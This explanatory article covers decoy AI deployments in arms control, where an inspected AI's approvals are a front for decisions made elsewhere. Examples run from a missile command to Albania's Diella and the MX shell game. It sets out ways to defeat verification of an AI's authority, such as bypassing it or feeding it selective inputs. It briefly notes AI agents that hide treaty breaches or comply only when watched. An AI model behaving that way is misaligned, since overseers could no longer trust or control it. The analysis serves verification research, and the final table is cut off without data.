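# Decoy AI deployments: when an inspected AI is a front for decisions made elsewhere

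## What is a decoy AI deployment?

A decoy deployment is the visible use of an inspected AI model in a role where someone or something else makes the real decisions. The problem belongs to arms control, in which rival states limit their weapons and check each other's compliance. It arises when armed forces hand decisions to AI and their rivals want assurances about how that AI will behave. Few published works discuss the problem by name, though several describe parts of it.

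Suppose two states, A and B, have missiles that can reach each other. They agree that an AI model, which experts from both sides have examined, must approve every order from A's regional missile command, whether the order is to move launchers, raise the alert level or fire. The model refuses any order that would break the limits in the agreement. B, the inspecting state, sends inspectors to A, the inspected state. They find the model installed at the command's headquarters, watch orders go in and approvals and refusals come out, and leave satisfied. In a mutual agreement, each state would have both roles.

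The inspectors have good reason to be satisfied only if three claims hold:

1. The properties claim: the model behaves as the agreement requires, and refuses the orders it ought to refuse.
2. The identity claim: the model that B examined is the model now running at the headquarters.
3. The authority claim: the model's outputs govern what the command does.

Suppose that A's generals make their decisions in another building, with the help of a second AI system that B doesn't know about, and that the missile crews act on orders from there. The headquarters keeps sending orders to the inspected model, most of them routine, and the model keeps ruling on them correctly. The properties claim is still true, and so is the identity claim, since nobody has swapped or altered the model. Only the authority claim is false, and that claim was B's reason for wanting the agreement. A cruder version, in which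 the model sees every order but the crews carry out the ones it refuses, would have the same effect.

In this example, the inspected model is the verified model, and the generals and their second system are the hidden decision-maker. A hidden decision-maker doesn't have to include any AI and could be a few officers with a telephone.

### What the inspectors can examine

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Developers set these numbers by training, which means repeatedly adjusting them to improve the program's outputs. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer takes an input, such as the text of an order, does arithmetic on it using the weights, and produces an output, such as "approve" or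 "refuse". Large models usually run on specialised chips in data centres.

A model's output has no effect until something acts on it, such as software that releases a launcher or an officer who reads a screen. An inspector can learn a good deal about whether the model would approve an order by studying and testing it, but can't learn that way whether the crews wait for its decision. The authority claim is about the command around the model, so an inspector has to look for the evidence there.

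Such checking is called verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told a 1988 hearing on a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Shultz still judged the treaty's provisions good enough. According to Harack and colleagues, verification serves to detect violations, deter states from attempting them, and let compliant states show that they are complying.

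B can photograph A's bases from orbit and run spies without A's help. But B cannot see from orbit what a computer is calculating, so checks on AI depend heavily on A's cooperation. The openness that proves compliance may also expose secrets that an enemy could use, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. A missile command is close to the worst place to face that tradeoff. In the same survey, they assume that states will try to demonstrate their compliance while also looking for ways around the checks, which is what a state running a decoy deployment does.

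Harack and colleagues also leave aside agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because a rule is verifiable, even in theory, only if keeping or breaking it produces evidence that the other side could learn of. This affects how A and B word their treaty. B could not check a clause that says "A intends to respect the model's rulings", but it might be able to check "No order reaches a missile crew without the model's approval", because that clause describes events, which can leave traces.

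Inspectors usually start from a declaration, in which the inspected state lists the sites, computers and models that the agreement covers. Activity on the list is declared, and relevant activity left off it is undeclared. A list can be accurate but incomplete, and omissions are much harder to find than errors. Harack and colleagues observe that, under an agreement to share research, checking the research a state hands over is comparatively easy, but it may be impossible to know whether the state also did other research in secret. Their example is civilian, but the same difference applies here. A's declaration accurately names one model at one headquarters but omits the second system in the other building, which B cannot find by examining the declared model, however carefully.

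### Why states might want such an agreement

A gives up freedom of action when it lets a model block its orders, so it needs a reason to agree. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, offers one. It proposes AI agents that carry out the instructions of the state deploying them except where an instruction, or a step towards fulfilling it, would breach a treaty that the states have designated for the purpose. (An agent, in this sense, is a model together with the software and tools that let it act over many steps.)

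*Treaty-Following AI* contrasts such agents with "henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to their government and indifferent to law. A human officer ordered to break a treaty may balk, leak the order to the press, or worry about prosecution at home and sanctions abroad. A henchman would do none of this, and it may be better at hiding the violation. The paper cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to AI became more dishonest, and in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Henchmen also create a problem for a government that intends to keep its treaties. Its rivals can hardly distinguish a violation it ordered from one that an agent committed unasked because the agent judged it useful, and they may assume the worst in either case.

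Treaty-following agents would take the violation off the table before anyone had to argue about who ordered it. In one simple design, the agent reasons in writing before it acts:

- It looks for possible treaty problems in the goal it has received and in its own plan for reaching that goal.
- It finds the provision that might apply and works through the plausible readings.
- If the text leaves doubt, it may turn to other rules of international law, or to the rulings of a tribunal that the parties have set up.
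- It estimates whether the likelihood of a breach falls within a level of legal risk that the parties accept, and refuses to act if it does not.

At A's headquarters, an order to move launchers into a zone where the treaty bans them would conflict with the relevant clause at the second step and go no further unless an exception applied. B would gain a promise that depends less on the goodwill of whoever commands A's missiles next year. A could make that promise while admitting fewer inspectors to its bases, and in a mutual agreement B would make the same promise to A.

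The properties claim covers whether a model can be trusted to read a treaty, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which AI-written briefs were submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition for students in 2025. They scored from average to superior, with a few near-perfect marks. Judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. A harder problem is that an agent might follow the treaty under observation and break it when nobody is watching. Scher and Thiergart also suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they judged that a few years of substantial work would probably make this feasible for the systems of that time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

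A decoy deployment does not depend on any of these weaknesses. It would work just as well, and perhaps better, if the model interpreted the treaty perfectly and never misbehaved, because B's inspectors would have less reason to keep looking.

### Where the worry already appears

*Treaty-Following AI* concedes that its proposal solves one verification problem but creates others. B would no longer need to ask whether A's officials could order their agents to break the treaty, but it would need to ask whether A had really deployed treaty-following agents and kept them that way. The article comes closest to the decoy problem in a parenthetical remark about which agents a treaty should cover. If the treaty binds only agents in certain roles, a state could evade it by routing the prohibited actions through agents in a different government department. For example, A's missile command could keep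 its treaty-following model while an agent at the intelligence ministry directed the launchers.

The article also raises the possibility of hidden data centres, and of agents that private parties nominally operate so that the state can disown them. It is fairly optimistic about the data centres, arguing that many states would struggle to hide one from rivals who can monitor the load on an electricity grid, track locations and use ordinary espionage. This argument is strong where the hidden decision-maker needs a great deal of computing, but weaker where the second system runs on modest hardware. It does not apply to the officers with a telephone.

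Harack and colleagues make a similar point about weapons. Suppose a treaty forbids the AI inside a weapon from firing it, and inspectors confirm from the hardware that the AI cannot. A remote automated system could still send the signal to fire, so machines would control a weapon that is not itself fully automated. Harack and colleagues add that the rule would keep some value, because the weapon would have to stay in contact with the remote system, and an enemy can jam radio links. This need for contact reassures B less in the case of a fixed headquarters, which has to communicate with its crews anyway.

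Both examples differ somewhat from the case of A and B. The first concerns agents outside a treaty's scope, and the second concerns a limit on what a device can do by itself, whereas A has accepted a model with the power to refuse. They are close analogies to a decoy deployment because in all three cases inspectors can examine one component thoroughly and still know nothing about another that can produce the same action.

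### The position in December 2026

Studies of such agreements discuss them as future possibilities. *Treaty-Following AI* writes of treaties that states may conclude "soon or eventually", and Harack and colleagues describe the agreements they consider for AI-enabled weapons as "currently a distant hypothetical". By their account, states' current talks on such weapons favour weak and very indirect verification, in which each state applies its own reading of the rules through its own procedures and outsiders see almost none of the details. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about rules for computation in data centres, which they consider unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of such effort.

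The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, does not provide for anything like B's inspection. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text. Developers of the most advanced models commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to maintain the means to shut models down, and to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration does not mention military AI or states inspecting one another. The outside testing it promises is relevant to the properties claim, but B would not learn from it which model A had installed at a headquarters, let alone whether anyone there obeyed it.

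The declaration's text was still changing in the days around the signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and ten companies and remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version of 10 November lists nine governments and nine companies. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results, without specifying how this would be done. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that neither the United States nor China had signed it, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Scher and Thiergart ask how these two governments could check on each other under a bilateral AI agreement.

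## What does it mean for an AI system to hold decision authority?

The treaty between A and B can give the verified model the right to approve or refuse orders, but that right doesn't guarantee that the model controls what the missile crews do. Economists call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that the company's divisions send them.

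### How information moves real authority

Aghion and Tirole build a small mathematical model to explain why people with the right to decide so often follow someone else's choice. A superior can pick one of several projects, or none, and a subordinate can propose one. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both then put effort into learning what every project is worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*.

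The superior's favourite project is worth *V* to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth less to the superior on average, αV, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well their interests match. Three things can happen:

- The superior is informed and picks the project worth V.
- Only the subordinate is informed, and proposes the project that suits the subordinate best. The superior accepts, because αV is better than nothing and a blind guess is worse than nothing.
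- Neither is informed, and they do nothing.

The superior's expected gain is therefore E·V + (1 − E)·e·α·V, minus the cost of effort. Suppose that E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. Out of 100 decisions that an organisation chart would assign to the superior, the superior makes 20, the subordinate's proposal prevails in 72, and nothing happens in 8. Before the cost of effort, the superior gains an average of 0.704V per decision, compared with 0.2V from rejecting every proposal. The superior therefore does better by deferring, even though this leaves the subordinate in control of most of what the organisation does.

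At a missile command, real authority can shift to the model or to the staff. If officers hold the right to decide, but the verified model has processed far more sensor reports than they could read, the model may acquire real authority that nobody granted it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to subordinates, and a commander in a crisis faces both. If the treaty instead gives the model the right to decide, the staff may know the situation first-hand while the model has only the information they submit. Real authority then tends to move to the staff.

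The theory assumes that formal authority is binding. A superior who keeps it can always overrule the subordinate, and one who gives it away by contract cannot. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that decision rights cannot be formally delegated within a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A's government is in the boss's position. No court above it could make the crews obey the model, so the model's authority under the treaty is only the government's promise not to overrule it, and the government could break that promise in the middle of a crisis.

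### Influence

B therefore needs a way to measure how much the model's outputs matter in practice. One measure is influence, the probability that the action taken would have been different if the verified model's output had been different, all else equal.

In a hypothetical command, an honest commander decides 100 times whether to carry out an order or drop it, following the model 95 times and overriding it 5 times. The opposite output would have changed the commander's action in the 95 cases but not in the other 5. The model's output matches the action 95% of the time, and its influence is about 0.95.

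Now suppose a hidden decision-maker settles all 100 matters first, without looking at the model's output, and the model happens to agree 95 times. Reversing any of the model's outputs would not have changed a decision.

| | Honest command | Decoy deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the action | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Action would change if the output changed | about 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
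| Influence | about 0.95 | 0 |

An inspector reading the logs sees only the first row. To tell the two commands apart, someone has to change the model's output and see whether the action changes too. B would also have to find a way to do that at a working missile command without causing the sort of accident that the treaty is meant to prevent.

A high rate of agreement can easily arise by chance. If the hidden decision-maker approves 97% of orders and the model approves 96%, they will agree on about 93% of them even if their judgements are independent (0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04). Most orders at a military headquarters are routine, and two competent judges would agree even more often.

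The logs still put an upper limit on the model's influence. If there are only two possible actions and nobody defies the model for the sake of it, influence cannot be higher than the rate of agreement. For example, if accurate logs show that a command overrode its model in 60 of 100 decisions, the model's influence was at most 0.4. Logs can therefore reveal that people openly disregard a model, but 95% agreement is compatible with any influence from 0 to 0.95. Even the honest commander's figure is an estimate, since the commander may sometimes have followed the model only because its output matched a decision already made.

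### Four ways to be present without deciding

The simplest way to deprive a model of real authority is to ignore it. The model receives orders and returns rulings, but nobody who instructs the crews looks at its rulings, so it has no influence, as in the decoy deployment above.

Consulting the model after the decision has the same effect. For example, officers might send an order to the crews at 9:00 and submit it to the model at 9:10. The log then contains a genuine approval that could not have affected the decision. Timestamps can reveal this, because the approval will be later than the order unless someone has falsified one of the times.

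A command can also follow the model on small matters and overrule it on large ones. Suppose that 95 of the 100 decisions concern maintenance and exercises, and 5 concern putting missiles on alert. If the command follows the model on the 95 and overrides it on the 5, the model's average influence is 0.95, the same as under the honest commander, even though the command overrode it on every decision that B cares about.

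An arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation shows why a government might settle into this pattern. The subordinate acts without asking first, and the superior can reverse the action afterwards, though doing so causes the superior some harm. If that harm outweighs what is at stake in a minor decision but not what is at stake in a major one, the superior will let the minor ones stand and reverse the major ones. Each override also has drawbacks for A's government, chiefly the risk that B finds out, so the government has reason to save its overrides for the orders that the treaty was written to prevent. B would need a separate influence figure for each class of decision, and in a peaceful year the most serious class may contain no decisions to measure.

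Selecting the model's inputs is the hardest method to detect, because the command can follow the model's decision every time. Suppose the model approves a higher alert level only when there is good evidence of an attack. The staff pass on radar reports that suggest an attack and withhold reports that would give another explanation for them. The model approves, and the crews comply, but they would have stood down if it had refused. The model's influence is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though the staff determined the outcome by choosing its inputs.

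The influence test fails here because it examines only the last step. The action is m(x), where x is the information that the staff submit and m is how the model turns that information into a ruling. Changing the ruling changes the action, so the model passes the test. But whoever chooses x can obtain any action that the model would permit on some believable set of facts. They can't obtain an order of a kind that the model refuses whatever the facts, so a flat prohibition is less vulnerable to steering than a rule with exceptions for emergencies.

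Staff may have a motive to filter information even if nobody tells them to. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains by helping the superior become better informed only if β is greater than e. Here β is the share of the full benefit the subordinate can expect when the superior's favourite project goes ahead, and e is again the probability that the subordinate is informed. If β is 0.3 and e is 0.9, the subordinate does better by keeping quiet. Well-informed officers who disagree with the model's rules would be in much the same position.

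Aghion and Tirole also point out a partial remedy. A poorly informed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate discloses facts that rule out the worst option. Similarly, the treaty could require the model to refuse every order unless the staff supply evidence that the order is permitted. This depends on what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can check at no cost. A radar reading that reaches the model through A's own computers may not qualify.

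### Deciding alone, vetoing and advising

The role the treaty gives the model determines what B has to prove. The most demanding role is sole decision-maker, where the crews do everything the model orders and nothing else. B would have to establish exclusivity, the claim that no route to an action bypasses the verified model. It would also have to establish that the crews carry out the model's orders, since a general who quietly cancels them is also making decisions. Because nobody else is supposed to have any say, B would also need assurance that the model's information is accurate and omits nothing relevant.

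A veto requires less. The model in the example from A's headquarters has only a veto, since it can block an order but cannot issue one. B needs to show that no order takes effect without the model's approval, but does not need to know who thought of an order or what happens to it after approval. If the generals drop an approved order, they have not broken the treaty. Their second AI system could even draft every order, and B would still have what it bargained for as long as each order had to pass the model and a refusal was final. A hidden decision-maker can defeat a veto only by going around it or by feeding the model misleading information. Whether engineers can make a veto physically difficult to bypass by building it into the weapons depends on hardware and command procedures.

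When used this way, the influence figure should cover only the orders that someone wanted to carry out, because the model's ruling makes no difference to an order that the generals would have dropped anyway.

An advisory role for the AI requires the least of A, and B can hardly check it. B could confirm that the advice arrived before the decision and that an officer opened it. If the officer then ignored the advice, B could not call that a violation, because officers are free to disagree with an adviser. Any influence between 0 and 1 would be consistent with the treaty. To hold A to more than delivering the advice, B would have to prove that the officer gave it weight, a requirement close to the clauses about intentions that Harack and colleagues regard as unverifiable. An adviser may still end up with more real authority than a model with a veto if the officers know little and trust it.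 That authority would depend on the officers' habits, which A could change without telling anyone.

### How courts find the real decision-maker

Courts have dealt with a similar question about companies for more than a century, because owners and advisers sometimes run a company through directors who do little more than sign the papers. British law calls some of these people shadow directors, defined in the Companies Act 2006 as people whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. The Act exempts people who only give professional advice. Shadow directors can owe duties to the company, and courts can ban them from running other companies.

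In *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994), the judge, Peter Millett, said a claimant must show who the official directors are, that the outsider told them how to act, that they acted accordingly, and that they were accustomed to doing so. He expected a pattern in which the board exercised no judgement of its own. The Court of Appeal took a broader view in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), holding that real influence over part of the company's affairs could be enough and that the directors need not always have surrendered their discretion. Outsiders could not avoid this finding by calling their instructions advice, because the court would judge from all the evidence what the communications amounted to.

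Tax authorities face the same problem when a company claims to be run from a country where it has little more than a mailing address. Many tax treaties have settled such disputes by the company's place of effective management. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose model tax treaty is widely used, has described this as the place where the key management and commercial decisions are in substance made. Since 2017, its model treaty has left the two countries' tax authorities to negotiate the answer, with effective management as one factor.

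British courts use a related test called central management and control. In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1960), three companies in East Africa had rules that gave their management to local boards meeting outside the United Kingdom, but the parent company's directors in London made the important decisions. The House of Lords held that the companies were resident in Britain because they were actually managed there, despite their rules. In *Bywater Investments v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia reached a similar result about companies whose foreign directors met only to carry out decisions a Sydney accountant had already made.

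The evidence in these cases is mostly circumstantial. Courts read letters, emails and drafts to see who proposed a decision and when. They compare a meeting's minutes with what people were doing beforehand, and hear directors questioned about what they knew when they signed and whether they had ever refused. Even minutes in perfect order do not settle who made the decision, for much the same reason that 95% agreement does not.

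Two further British cases concern a director who signs what others have prepared. In *Wood v Holden* (2006), a Dutch trust company was the director of another Dutch company and approved transactions that accountants had planned and documented. The Court of Appeal held that the second company was resident in the Netherlands. The accountants had advised and influenced the director but had not taken over its function, and a decision the director made with little information still counted. But in *Laerstate BV v HMRC* (2009), the tribunal held that signing documents does not count as managing a company if the signatory lacks even the minimum information needed to decide whether to sign.

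These two rulings would catch a model at A's headquarters that approved orders it had no means of assessing. They would be less likely to catch one that received a plausible but selective file, so the legal test shares some of the influence test's weakness against selected inputs. Courts also have powers that B would lack. They can order people to hand over documents, compel witnesses to attend and punish them for lying, and in civil cases they need only decide which account is more probable. They usually do this years later, often after the company has failed and a liquidator has taken over its files, whereas B would want its answer while A's command was still operating and its officers were still loyal.

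### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a cabinet minister and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

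Diella had no formal authority from the start. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), a report by the German public broadcaster DW, found that the presidential decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella among its 16 members. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The Tirana Times also reported that the decree made him directly responsible. According to DW, Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, which rules out software. The avatar nevertheless described itself as "constitutional" in a video shown to parliament in September 2025.

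Even without formal authority, Diella could have had real authority if officials habitually followed its advice. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. It was still answering users' simple questions on the portal, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had published no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Its public role was much larger. *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a New York Times report by Jakes, describes it speaking at international conferences and becoming the face of Rama's campaign against corruption.

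The Kosovo newspaper Koha gives a conflicting account, citing a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI-powered ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with later reports. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), published in August, still described monitoring state purchases and evaluating tenders as things Diella would do eventually. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The better evidence suggests that Diella had not decided any tender by then, so it had no influence over tenders to measure.

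People working for AKSHI ran Diella. According to Koha, the agency operates the government's digital infrastructure and controls Diella along with many other public systems. It has been under the direct control of the prime minister's office since 2017, according to the Albanian Mechanism's blog post *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against the agency's leaders. They accused the director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders, as Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reported. IntelliNews relays later findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists:

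- Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.
- They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him, to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.
- Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.
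- The director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies faced charges, but by August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted.

The tender for Diella's own development was not among those the scheme allegedly affected, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone used Diella to rig a contract or cover one up. The allegations are relevant because Rama has promised that Diella will evaluate tenders. If it does, it will run on AKSHI's systems, and whoever controls those systems may be able to choose which bids and records it receives. Even if Diella is immune to bribes, as Rama says, its evaluations could still favour the bidder that the staff preferred.

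Diella is not fully a decoy deployment, because no foreign inspectors relied on it and Rama openly described its work on tenders as still to come. Reporters could see that Diella had less power than its title implied because Albania publishes its decrees and Diella's only working product was on a public website. B would have neither kind of evidence at a missile headquarters.

Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in October 2026 that the use of AI in public procurement would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. On 17 November Rama attended the launch of a new centralised purchasing system and said that Diella would oversee the process, as 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella soon, according to Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të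 ri virtual*. Overseeing could mean a veto, advice or neither. It would be a veto only if officials could not sign a contract that Diella had rejected, and even then Diella's authority would depend largely on who prepared the files.

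## What did the MX missile shell game hide, and what did it let the other side count?

A missile command has secrets to protect even when it is keeping its treaties, so B can't expect A to let it inspect everything. The United States faced a similar conflict in the late 1970s. It planned to hide 200 new MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the desert, while still letting Soviet satellites confirm that there were no more than 200. The plan became known as a shell game, after the street trick in which a pea sits under one of several shells. The United States never built the system, but its designers worked out in some detail how a state could hide where its missiles were while proving how many it had.

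### From fixed silos to a shell game

In 1979 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles in fixed underground silos. Soule and Davison (1979), in the Congressional Budget Office study *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy more than 90% of them by the early to middle 1980s, mainly because Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators that the Soviet Union had begun developing a new guidance system for its SS-18 missile in December 1977 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *MX Missile Basing Mode*, 1980). He expected the SS-18s alone to carry about 3,000 warheads by 1983, each able to destroy a silo.

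Some critics thought this danger existed only in calculations. Medalia (1981) sets out their reasons in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a Congressional Research Service report. Neither side had ever flown these missiles over the North Pole, the first explosions could knock later warheads off course, and thousands of warheads would have to arrive on schedule in an attack that nobody could rehearse. The usual reply was that deterrence depended on whether Soviet leaders believed they could destroy the silos.

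The Pentagon considered putting the missiles on aircraft, submarines and trucks that would use public roads. It rejected a covered trench because a blast at one point could travel along it and destroy the missile anywhere inside. By early 1978 Perry and his colleagues preferred to move about 200 missiles among some 5,000 hardened shelters. With 23 shelters for each missile, an attacker who didn't know which one was occupied would need at least 23 warheads to be sure of destroying a missile that carried 10. By comparison, one or two warheads could destroy a Minuteman in a silo, which carried three.

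President Carter announced the plan on 7 September 1979. Shortly before, Time magazine had described a version in which a giant vehicle would haul each missile around an oval road, which gave the plan its other nickname, the racetrack. The Pentagon redesigned this layout in April 1980, and in May Defense Secretary Harold Brown told senators they could consider the racetrack dead. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, published its study in 1981, so it judged the later plan. Both versions had the same number of missiles and shelters.

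| | Racetrack, 1979 | Straight-road version, 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Closed oval, 10 to 15 miles long | Straight, or following the shape of the valley |
| Cover while loading | A separate shield vehicle | The body of the transporter |
| Dummy load | 96 tons of weights | A 250-ton arch of steel and concrete |
| Launch | Up through the shelter roof | After rolling out of the shelter door |

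Both versions used horizontal shelters, although vertical ones were cheaper. Soule and Davison trace the interest in horizontal shelters to worries that the other side would struggle to monitor the number of missiles in a vertical system. Brown gave the military reason that missiles in vertical shelters would take too long to move if their positions leaked. Both explanations could be true, though the Pentagon denied that arms control had driven the design.

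On 2 October 1981, President Reagan recommended abandoning the shelters and putting the first MX missiles in strengthened silos instead. Medalia attributes Reagan's earlier opposition to the plan's cost, complexity and effects on Nevada and Utah. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the hiding or the counting would have failed.

### Keeping the location secret

The Air Force called this task "preservation of location uncertainty." In the later version, each missile had its own cluster of 23 shelters along one road and its own transporter, a huge enclosed truck. Each shelter contained either the missile and its launcher or a mass simulator, a dummy that imitated their weight and other detectable properties. The transporter carried a dummy whenever it wasn't carrying the missile, so the 23 shelters and the transporter together held one missile and 23 dummies.

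The missile would spend about 99% of its time sitting in a shelter. Every few months the crew would take it away for maintenance and then return it to the cluster:

1. The transporter sets out with the missile inside, where nobody can see it.
2. It backs up to the door of a shelter, and its body blocks the view of whatever passes between truck and shelter.
3. It repeats the stop at all 23 shelters. At one of them the crew leave the missile and take away a dummy, and at the others they go through the same motions, for instance by exchanging one dummy for another.

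An observer would see 23 stops that looked alike and have only a 1 in 23 chance of guessing the right shelter. But the stops also had to seem alike to every instrument the Soviet Union might use. According to Medalia, a missile in a shelter can be detected by its sound, heat, radiation, magnetism, chemical traces, ground vibration or radio traffic. The 1979 design dealt with some of these. The weights were meant to keep the vehicle's rumble the same after it dropped off its missile, and other equipment on board would constantly emit as much heat and as many gamma rays as an MX.

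The secret could leak in two ways. If Soviet agents planted a sensor in one shelter, they would learn about only one cluster. The Pentagon conceded to the Senate Appropriations Committee that this might happen in a few shelters, but argued that agents would have to bug hundreds to make a significant difference, and that the United States would notice. A flaw in the dummies would be far worse, because if the real missile differed from them in a single property that satellites or ground sensors could detect, the Soviet Union could aim at 200 shelters and ignore the other 4,400.

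OTA, as Medalia quotes it, regarded keeping the missiles' locations secret as "the equivalent of a new technology" in difficulty, which was discouraging because the locations had to stay secret for decades. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the United States could protect them through the 1980s but worried about whether it still could 20 or 25 years later. Critics added that the United States would never know whether it had succeeded, because an enemy that had learned the locations would keep quiet.

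Supporters replied that Soviet leaders couldn't be certain either, and that an attack would risk their country on the belief that they had found every missile. The Air Force also planned to have a team of experts try to find the missiles, using more information than it expected Soviet analysts to have. Perry said he had high confidence that the locations would stay secret. Yet he also wanted horizontal shelters, largely so that the missiles could move quickly if the Soviets found them. The Air Force estimated that these shelters would cost about $3 billion more than comparable vertical ones. His preference looks like sensible insurance, and it shows that the Pentagon didn't want to depend on secrecy alone.

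### Letting satellites count

The planners had to consider SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, limited each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. If every MX shelter had counted as a launcher, the 4,600 shelters alone would have broken the limit. Perry therefore stressed that a shelter was "only a concrete garage" and that the launcher always travelled with the missile. The United States still had to show that 22 of the 23 shelters in each cluster held no missile.

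It proposed to do so without letting Soviet inspectors onto the sites. Satellites would do the checking, and the Air Force would arrange its own work so that they could see what they needed to:

- Workers would do as much of the assembly as possible in the open, in a designated area.
- Special transporters would take the assembled missiles to the clusters slowly, along special roads that satellites could recognise.
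- A large mound of earth would block the entrance to each cluster. It would take at least a day to move, and the transporters couldn't leave the road to drive around it.
- Shelters and transporters would have openings, known as SALT ports, that crews could uncover so that satellites could look inside.

Perry estimated that these measures would cost less than $1 billion, in a programme of about $34 billion. Together they let the Soviet Union watch a single missile enter each cluster and later challenge the United States to prove that no second missile had joined it. In response to a challenge, the United States would uncover every shelter in the cluster. The Soviet side could choose the time and a "reasonable number" of shelters, but Perry didn't want to expose too many missiles at once. Time's earlier account of the racetrack, by contrast, described all the roofs opening together.

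Uncovering a whole cluster would reveal where its missile was, but that information would become useless once the transporter had made another round. The count would stay valid as long as the mound remained in place. The system could therefore hide the missile's location and still allow a count, because the location changed often and the count was supposed never to change. To serve both aims, the dummies had to match the missile when the shelter was closed and look different from it when the shelter was open.

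The count covered only the sites that the United States had declared, and counts of Soviet silos had the same limit. Soule and Davison point out that both countries routinely built more missiles than they deployed, for tests, training and spares, and that SALT II did not limit these stockpiles because production was hard to monitor. If the Soviet Union found a way to launch missiles from outside its silos, an accurate count of the silos would understate the threat. Soule and Davison calculated that 5,500 more shelters, costing up to $14 billion, could absorb 4,500 undeclared warheads.

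Perry said that if the Soviet Union copied the idea, the United States would demand the same cooperation in return. Opponents doubted this would be enough, partly because the Soviet Union could close off vast areas of land, while the Air Force had promised ranchers and miners access right up to the shelter fences. A critic in The New York Review of Books warned that the MX could lead the Soviet Union to build missile systems that the United States could not verify.

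### What a sample of clusters can find

Under Perry's offer, the Soviet Union would see inside only some of the clusters at a time. If it could choose 10 of the 200 at random and have all their shelters uncovered, it would have a 5% chance of finding an extra missile hidden in one cluster.

If 20 clusters had an extra missile, the Soviet Union would catch the United States unless all 10 choices fell among the 180 honest clusters. The chance of that is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198, and so on for ten terms, ending with 171/191. The product is about 0.34, so the chance of finding at least one extra missile is about 66%. The same method gives the other figures here:

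| Clusters with an extra missile | Chance of detection, 10 clusters opened | Chance of detection, 50 clusters opened |
|---|---|---|
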